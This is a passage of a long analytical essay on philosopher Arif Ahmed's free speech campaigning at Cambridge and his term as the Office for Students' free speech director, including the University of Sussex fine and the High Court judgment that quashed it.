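Toope welcomed the result as an "emphatic reaffirmation of free speech" and thanked the proposers, according to the University of Cambridge (2020). Ahmed said in Varsity's *University passes Statement on Freedom of Speech with amendments* that the council had written its draft in good faith.

Ahmed later said the result was itself evidence of self-censorship on a vast scale. That claim goes too far, because turnout across the ballots held at that time was 32.1%, and people who say nothing about a policy before voting against it may be busy rather than afraid. The refusals to sign are better evidence of fear, although the evidence for them is Ahmed's recollection.

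It is also doubtful whether the new statement would have saved Peterson's fellowship in 2019. The second amendment deals with speakers at events, and he had lost a research visit with no lectures. Ahmed nevertheless counted Peterson's return as one of the campaign's successes. Another came in May 2021, when Toope withdrew a university list of "microaggressions", or small slights, that students could report anonymously. The list included stereotyping religions and raising one's eyebrows in the wrong way.

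### His case for free speech

In *How Cambridge succumbed to censorship*, Ahmed (2021) argues that universities exist to promote knowledge and to teach students to think for themselves, and that open discussion is the best way to do both. He concludes that free speech should take priority over emotional safety. He told spiked that a student who never meets a challenge to his deepest beliefs has wasted his fees.

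This view of universities is also why Ahmed says they should not take political positions. In a January 2022 article for UnHerd, he complained that universities now campaign openly for political ends, citing Sussex's promise to help dismantle structures that lead to racial inequality. In Varsity's *‘Free speech so important it should be taught alongside consent’*, he said that universities are "not moral institutions" and have no mechanism for finding out what their members think. Cambridge does have such a mechanism, the Regent House ballot, which he had just used himself, but a majority vote would still commit the minority to a view they reject.

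Ahmed would allow restrictions only where speech crosses a "clear and serious line", such as inciting violence or breaching legal confidentiality. If a looser connection with harm were enough, he argued, officials could easily suppress support for Palestinian rights by linking it to racism or violence. He told Varsity that the people who set the limits of speech are usually those in power. His examples were Section 28, the Thatcher-era law that banned the "promotion of homosexuality" in schools, and the McCarthy-era persecution of suspected communists in the United States. For this reason, he described free speech as "deeply radical and progressive". He also thought Prevent was repressive and had led Muslims to censor themselves, and he suspected Cambridge of double standards because it worked with institutions that did not promote free speech.

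People on both sides of these disputes say that they have been silenced, which makes Ahmed's position harder to defend. He told spiked that silencing somebody means physically stopping them from speaking, not contradicting them. By that definition, the colleagues who would not sign his petition had not been silenced. His partial answer is that academics are afraid of being punished by their employers, not of looking like idiots. He cited a UCU survey in which 35.5% of academics said they censored themselves. But he said people also feared ostracism by colleagues, and colleagues who ostracise someone are mostly exercising their own freedoms.

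In an article for The Round Table, a journal of Commonwealth affairs, Ahmed wrote that free speech in Britain was "more gravely threatened than at almost any time since 1689". This is hard to believe, since Cambridge kept religious tests for its fellowships until 1871.

Ahmed had three practical proposals. Faculties, colleges and students' unions should decide contested questions by secret ballot, so that members gain nothing by voting for a fashionable view they don't hold. Every university should employ an officer whose only job is to enforce its free speech duties. New students should have an introduction to free speech alongside their training on consent, sexual health and fire safety. It would tell them that they and others can say almost anything at university, and that being offended is not automatically a reason to complain. He thought they needed to hear this because wanting to suppress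 opposing views is "a very natural impulse".

### Kathleen Stock

Kathleen Stock, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, holds the "gender-critical" view that biological sex is real and important and that gender identity should not replace it in law and policy. She resigned in 2021 after students protested against her and colleagues attacked her on social media.

Ahmed defended her in print. Julian Petley, a critic of his who writes on the media law blog Inforrm, quotes two of Ahmed's articles. In Index on Censorship, Ahmed described her treatment as "wholesale censorship, by a mob" of a legitimate view, and said the Sussex authorities had supported her far too late. In a collection for the think tank Politeia, he wrote that her employer seemed to have let the harassment escalate for three years. These public judgements of Sussex's conduct became important when the OfS investigated the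 university.

### The IHRA definition of antisemitism

In February 2021 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, announced plans for a law on free speech in universities. He also wanted every university to adopt the working definition of antisemitism published by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which comes with examples, some about Israel. In *Response to the new announcements on free speech and academic freedom*, Ahmed welcomed the law but was "strongly against" the requirement. Adopting the definition, he wrote, "obstructs perfectly legitimate defence of Palestinian rights" and "chills free speech on a matter of the first importance". He hoped the new free speech duties would rule it out.

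By June 2023 he had changed his mind. Campaign Against Antisemitism's *New free speech tsar now acknowledges importance and actual effects* (2023) reproduces what he wrote in The Times when the government announced his appointment to the OfS. He called the definition "an important tool for understanding how antisemitism manifests itself in the 21st century", but added that it "must not restrict legitimate political speech and protest". He said he changed his view because he had seen at Cambridge that the definition could coexist with strong support for free speech, and because a parliamentary task force had asked 56 universities that had adopted it and none reported that it had restricted speech.

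The second reason is weak by Ahmed's own standards. He had argued for years that people hide their self-censorship from their employers, so employers are unlikely to know how common it is.

The change did not satisfy everyone. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, had raised concerns about Ahmed before the appointment. In Jewish News' *Sunak’s free speech commissioner rows back on IHRA opposition*, he called Ahmed's earlier view "ill informed" and said Ahmed had no answer for students who keep quiet because they expect hostility. Pro-Palestinian campaigners at BRICUP (2025) have quoted Ahmed's 2021 statement against him.

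### The 2023 Act

Ahmed received an MBE in June 2021 for services to education. Gonville & Caius College's *Dr Ahmed gives evidence to Parliament on free speech* (2021) records that he gave evidence on 7 September to the committee examining Williamson's bill, and that the campaign group Index on Censorship gave him its Trustees' Award five days later. In January 2023 he began a four-year term on the board of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, but left after he was appointed to the OfS that June.

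The bill became the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 on 11 May. Universities already had a legal duty to protect free speech, but it was difficult for an individual to enforce. As passed, the 2023 Act made four main changes:

- Universities and colleges had to take "reasonably practicable" steps to secure lawful free speech, and also had to promote it. The Act extended the duty to secure free speech to students' unions.
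- Academics, students and visiting speakers who suffered from a breach could sue for compensation.
- The same groups could complain to the OfS through a new scheme, and the OfS could fine universities and students' unions.
- The OfS gained a Director for Freedom of Speech and Academic Freedom, with a seat on its board, to lead investigations and oversee the complaints scheme.

The duty covers only lawful speech and requires only reasonable steps, so its effect depends largely on what a regulator or a court considers reasonable. Ahmed wrote in 2021 that everything would depend on whether the regulator used its powers "impartially and with vigour". A later government cut back parts of the scheme.

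### The appointment and its reception

The government announced on 1 June 2023 that Ahmed would be the first director. That week students were protesting against a talk by Stock at the Oxford Union, a debating society. Ahmed warned in The Times that "democracy is at stake" because people were losing the habit of settling disputes by discussion. *University freedom of speech champion says 'democracy at stake'* (Freeman, 2023) reports his examples of possible breaches, including cancelling a talk under internal political pressure and disciplining a lecturer for provocative tweets. Another was "ideological" bias training, according to Eastern Eye.

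Ahmed promised to defend free speech by every available means and to be impartial. "Free speech for just one side is not free speech at all", he wrote, adding that he had no interest in promoting any government's views or in any "culture war". Later that year, he repeated the promise to university heads at a conference in Manchester and called the post "absolutely not political", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *New freedom-of-speech chief for universities says post ‘not political’*.

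Supporters disagreed about his politics. Toby Young, founder of the campaign group the Free Speech Union, was pleased that the new director was "broadly speaking, a man of the left", whereas the IEA had described him as a libertarian. Bryn Harris, the union's chief legal counsel, told Times Higher Education that Ahmed would probably examine university policies without waiting for complaints, and that some universities would be "in shock" at a consistent approach to free speech.

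Most of the critics objected to the role rather than to Ahmed. Will Davies, a sociologist at Goldsmiths, called it "a bit of a gimmick" and the free speech crisis overblown. Anne Corbett of LSE Consulting saw a "slippery slope" towards government interference in universities. Jo Grady, the UCU's general secretary, agreed that academic freedom was under serious threat, but blamed insecure contracts. Ahmed himself had written in 2021 that many of the academics who were afraid to speak were junior or on short-term contracts.

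Russell Group's *Director for Freedom of Speech and Academic Freedom* (2023), a statement from the association of large research universities, reported that English universities and colleges had approved more than 31,000 speakers or events in 2021/22 and rejected less than 1% of speakers, mostly for procedural or safety reasons. The figures suggest that outright bans were rare. They can't settle the dispute with Ahmed, who was mainly worried that people didn't dare to invite certain speakers or express certain opinions, because no university counts how often that happens.

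## Regulating free speech at the Office for Students, 2023 to 2026

Ahmed joined the OfS in August 2023, before the main parts of the 2023 Act had come into force. According to the OfS, in his first major speech as director, at King's College London, he spoke of "persistent and widespread concerns" that universities were silencing people through action or inaction. Times Higher Education's *With free speech act revised, will Arif Ahmed find his voice?* (2025) described him as "unusually quiet" in his first 18 months. This was probably partly because he did not yet have much to enforce.

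### The pause and the revised Act

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and the new education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, paused the Act days before its main duties were due to begin. In January 2025 she announced that it would go ahead without the right to sue universities for compensation and without duties for students' unions. The complaints scheme would remain, but students would not be able to use it.

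Ahmed welcomed the decision to proceed in the Office for Students' *Statement on government's free speech announcement*, though some people thought these changes limited his power. In March he said he was "looking forward to getting on with it" (Times Higher Education, *Free speech 'central' to OfS' work despite law changes*, 2025). The revision removed one of the Act's sanctions but made the regulator more important, because academics who cannot sue under the Act have to rely on the OfS to be competent and impartial. The Sussex case soon raised doubts about its competence and impartiality.

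### The three-step test

The remaining duties on universities, to secure free speech and to promote it, took effect on 1 August 2025. The OfS explained how it would interpret the first duty in Regulatory Advice 24, guidance that it published that June. A university that is considering a restriction should ask three questions in order:

1. Is the speech within the law? If not, the university has no duty to secure it.
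2. Are there reasonably practicable steps that would secure it? If so, the university should take them and leave the speech alone.
3. If there are no such steps, does the law provide for the restriction, and is it proportionate under the European Convention on Human Rights?

Suppose protesters threaten to disrupt a lawful lecture on immigration. The university should first try using stewards or moving the lecture to a room that is easier to protect. If such steps would not work, it may restrict the event, but only as far as necessary. It might be proportionate to postpone the lecture, for example, but not to ban the speaker.

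A university can nearly always secure speech by not restricting it, so one that takes the questions strictly in order may stop at the second and never reach the third, which concerns proportionality. In *The tone has changed on free speech, but the architecture hasn't* (2026), Jim Dickinson of Wonkhe, a higher education policy website, complained that the OfS used its flowcharts to tell universities to "almost never" restrict lawful speech. On the other reading, a university must weigh proportionality from the start, when it decides which steps are reasonable. The High Court had to deal with this disagreement in the Sussex case.

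### The investigation at Sussex

In September 2021 the OfS board decided to look for cases where it could use its investigatory powers. On 22 October it opened an investigation into the University of Sussex, after student protests against Kathleen Stock. It had no power to investigate how a university had treated one person, so it examined Sussex's documents.

The most important was a two-page policy on trans and non-binary equality. Sussex had adopted it in 2018 from a template by a body that is now part of Advance HE, a higher education charity. About ten other universities had the same policy or a very similar one. The 2018 version required lecturers to "positively represent trans people". It also prohibited stereotypical assumptions about them and contained rules on "transphobic propaganda" and disciplinary action. Sussex dropped the requirement of positive representation in 2022. In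 2023 it added a safeguarding statement that the policy did not justify disproportionate restrictions on free speech, and it revised the text again in 2024.

When Ahmed arrived, the OfS decided that he should stay out of the investigation because he might have a conflict of interest, and he agreed. He had supported Stock in print and corresponded extensively with her. The OfS issued a provisional decision against Sussex in March 2024. On 15 October Ahmed joined the investigation team and in effect led it, overseen by the chief executive, Susan Lapworth. On 24 December the team sent its recommendations to the committee that would make the final decision.

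The committee announced on 27 March 2025 that the University of Sussex had breached two conditions of registration, the requirements a university must meet to stay on the OfS register. It found that the policy failed to uphold free speech and academic freedom, and that Sussex had broken its own rules about who could approve several documents. It fined the university a record £585,000. Sussex complained that the OfS had interviewed only Stock in three and a half years, and had refused or ignored at least nine requests for a meeting.

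### The judgment

Sussex applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. Mrs Justice Lieven heard the case in February 2026 and quashed the decision on 29 April. She did not rule on what had happened to Stock. The Judiciary's official summary, *The University of Sussex v The Office for Students* (2026), sets out her reasons.

The first concerned the regulator's powers. The condition on free speech applied only to a university's "governing documents", which Lieven held to be documents with some governing effect. In the University of Sussex's *Summary of the Judgment*, the university's barristers give its charter and statutes as examples. An equality policy is not a governing document, so the OfS had no power to find that it breached the condition.

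Lieven held that the OfS had also misread the law. It had relied on the policy restricting lawful speech, although its own guidance accepted that universities may sometimes do so. The Free Speech Union, which intervened in the case, argued that the OfS did not need to assess proportionality, but Lieven treated proportionality as part of the test. The OfS had also ignored the university's separate free speech code, which the regulator's final decision did not mention. Lieven held that the academic freedom rule protected academics from the risk of losing their jobs or privileges, and that the OfS had wrongly extended it to the risk of disciplinary proceedings.

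In their analysis of the judgment for Wonkhe, Kernohan and Dickinson quote Lieven's view that the rule against stereotypes was a proportionate way of promoting good teaching. At Cambridge, Ahmed had objected to the word "respectful" because a hostile complainant could stretch its meaning, and "stereotypical" is open to the same objection. Courts answer this objection by presuming that public bodies will apply their rules lawfully. That is reasonable for a court, but it will not reassure a lecturer who does not know how her head of department will interpret the rule.

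Stock was the only direct witness to a chilling effect, and her evidence related only to the 2018 policy. But Lieven observed that people silenced by a policy may be unwilling to come forward, and she held that the OfS had not been irrational to call the harm "significant and severe". Sussex accepted that the 2018 policy had breached the condition.

The finding about approval procedures was within the regulator's powers, so the ruling on governing documents would not have overturned it. It failed for two other reasons. The OfS had refused to consider whether Sussex had already put matters right, and it had decided the case with a closed mind, which lawyers call predetermination. Lieven based that second conclusion on several facts:

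- The OfS had wanted a "test case" from the beginning. Lapworth said in her witness statement that an investigation would benefit universities generally by "sending a strong signal".
- It refused to meet Sussex to discuss a settlement unless the university first accepted every alleged breach, and it took this position before it had reached even a provisional decision.
- It did not write to the other universities with the same policy until it had published the fine.
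- It disregarded the free speech code and the question of whether Sussex had remedied the breaches.

An independent committee had formally made the decision, but Lieven found too little evidence that it had thought about the case for itself. It had adopted the investigation team's entire draft.

### What the judge found about Ahmed

Lieven found no apparent bias in Ahmed's personal role that invalidated the decision. Ahmed was not the decision-maker and had joined the investigation after the provisional decision.

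This was a narrow finding. Times Higher Education's *Free speech tsar's position 'untenable', says Sussex v-c* (2026) quotes the judge as calling it "somewhat surprising" that the OfS put Ahmed in charge of the team after agreeing that he should not be involved. She also found that he and Lapworth were in the room when the committee made its decision and had "a very high degree of influence" over it. According to the university's barristers, she added that if Ahmed had been the decision-maker, she would in all probability have found that his mind was closed, but that as it was, "the die had already been well cast".

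The judge mainly criticised Lapworth, who had shaped the whole process and had left the OfS that month. It was Ahmed, though, who sent the letters to the other universities after the final decision. They drew attention to the breach and the fine, and Lieven took them as further evidence of the strategy.

Sasha Roseneil, the vice-chancellor of Sussex, said it was hard to see how the role of director could continue "with him in it". She said the result had been "determined from the very beginning", before Ahmed took over. If so, he did not cause the unfair result, but that doesn't explain why he accepted a role he had agreed was unsuitable for him. When he was appointed, he promised to be impartial, and leading this investigation made that promise harder to believe.

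Times Higher Education approached Ahmed for comment and printed no reply. Those in its report who sided with the regulator defended the OfS's work rather than Ahmed's part in it. Josh Fleming, the interim chief executive, said it had been "completely right" to pay attention to Sussex after Stock's departure. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician and founder member of the London Universities' Council for Academic Freedom, called the ruling "deeply disappointing" and said it had disabled one of the few tools for holding universities to account.

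In the Office for Students' *OfS responds to University of Sussex judgment*, Fleming said that a dozen institutions, including Sussex, had amended policies that restricted free speech. Making an example of one university may therefore have worked. Lieven had accepted that a finding against Sussex might give other universities an incentive, but held that this could not justify such a finding if the university had already remedied the breach.

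### Repairs at the regulator

The OfS did not appeal. Its chair, Edward Peck, said in the Office for Students' *University of Sussex judicial review* that more litigation would not serve students and that the regulator would soon have "sharper tools". Wonkhe's *OfS sets aside £660k to pay Sussex costs* reports that the regulator set aside £660,000 for the university's legal costs, £75,000 more than the fine.

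In June Jacqui Smith, the skills minister, said that the OfS could have handled Sussex better but "shouldn't back off" from free speech (Times Higher Education, *Smith*, 2026). The OfS revised Regulatory Advice 24 in August and narrowed its definition of governing documents. On 3 September it published *Lessons learned from the University of Sussex judicial review* (2026), with five lessons and 13 actions. The OfS admitted mistakes and promised a "no surprises" approach, in which it would contact universities early and use enforcement only where it thought this necessary. In *The OfS' response to its legal defeat is welcome but puzzling*, Roseneil (2026) welcomed the reforms but pointed out that the problem had been the OfS predetermining the case, not surprise.

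The complaints scheme, which is open to staff and visiting speakers, began on 1 September 2026, a year later than first expected. Smita Jamdar, a lawyer who advises universities, had doubted after the judgment that the OfS was ready to run it, because handling complaints requires a sound reading of the law and an open mind, and the court had found that the OfS lacked both. Saha thought the scheme was needed more than ever, since it gives individuals a quicker remedy than a long investigation followed by a court case.

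The Free Speech Union said the judgment left the 2023 Act "toothless", but this seems wrong, because Lieven applied the older rules. Kernohan and Dickinson note that the new duty is more demanding and that the OfS can enforce it directly. The Act also requires two new conditions of registration, which will apply to every registered university and college from 1 April 2027. Condition E11 covers governing documents and management, and condition E12 covers compliance with the free speech duties. A policy like the one at Sussex would probably not be a governing document under E11, but the OfS could examine it under E12.

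In September the OfS began a consultation on the guidance for these conditions, though not on their wording. Dickinson thought its tone had improved but found three faults:

- The draft guidance turns mere suggestions into signs of a breach, and covers teaching in astonishing detail, down to seating plans.
- One failure could count as a breach of both conditions, much as it did at Sussex.
- The outcome of a complaint can lead directly to regulatory action, but students have no access to this route because they cannot use the scheme.

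### Institutional neutrality

Ahmed had argued before his appointment that universities should not take political positions. As director, he connected this view with the law. Wonkhe's *We need to talk about Kalven*, whose title refers to a 1967 University of Chicago report in favour of neutrality, summarises his argument that academic freedom belongs to individuals, not institutions, and that an institution that takes a position may discourage its members from disagreeing. On this argument, neutrality follows from the duty to secure free speech and is not just his own preference.

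At a conference in March 2026 he was more cautious, saying that political statements by a university "may" have a chilling effect, particularly on academics with short-term contracts, and that there was "a lot of value" in neutrality (Times Higher Education's *Arif Ahmed urges university leaders to stay 'politically neutral'* (2026)). He said that academics have every right to express political views, but that the more senior somebody is, the harder it is to avoid seeming to speak for the institution. He also objected to job descriptions that require a belief in equality, diversity and inclusion, arguing that a university can require a mathematics lecturer to obey the Equality Act but should not "make windows into men's souls".

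In October, Ahmed warned that senior leaders risk chilling speech when they sign open letters supporting political causes, according to Times Higher Education's *Ahmed warns v-cs over open support for political causes* (2026).

The campaign group Alumni for Free Speech supported neutrality in a joint letter that May (AFFS, 2026). The letter quotes guidance in which Advance HE, the charity behind the Sussex template, warns that "strong positions on inclusion" may discourage people who hold different views.

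Wonkhe's article on Kalven accepts that it is risky to disagree with an employer's official position, but objects that the chilling effect "cuts both ways". Vice-chancellors are entitled to speak lawfully too, and a regulator with the power to fine their universities has told them to think carefully before they do. This advice could itself be a problem by the standard Ahmed applied to vague rules at Cambridge. The legal argument is also weaker than Ahmed suggested. A statement that nobody has to endorse does not restrict speech, and Lieven held that a chilling effect was irrelevant to academic freedom under the old condition. No court had yet tested the new duty when she gave judgment.

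Others think neutrality is impractical. Times Higher Education's *Drop 'mythology' of institutional neutrality, universities told* (2026) reported in November that university leaders found it increasingly hard to stay out of geopolitics, though they still wanted open debate on campus.

Pro-Palestinian critics doubt that Ahmed has been even-handed. In a letter of 28 November 2025, the campaign group BRICUP accused him of suppressing criticism of Israel by instructing universities to apply the substance of the IHRA definition of antisemitism, including its eleven illustrations. The accusation rests on BRICUP's interpretation of a message he had sent to university leaders. In 2021, Ahmed himself thought the definition risked suppressing such criticism.

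### Measuring the effect

Ahmed was still in post in November 2026, when he said the OfS would develop "quantitative as well as qualitative ways" to find out whether the new duties were working. He thought the National Student Survey might not be enough (Times Higher Education, *OfS looking at ways to test if free speech changes are working*, 2026). He is surely right, since the survey covers final-year undergraduates and no staff.

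In June 2025, shortly before the duties began, the Office for Students published a poll of about 1,200 research and teaching staff, which Ahmed cited in his speech *Freedom of speech and academic freedom*. The poll found that 21% did not feel free to discuss controversial topics in their teaching. Among academics from ethnic minorities the figure was 34%. A quarter of those who did not feel free said they feared physical attack.

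The OfS could repeat the poll, but any change in the results would be hard to interpret. The duties began at every English university on the same day, so there is no comparison group within England. Publicity about threats to free speech might also make academics more nervous, or more willing to admit they already were, and either would worsen the figures even if the duties were working.
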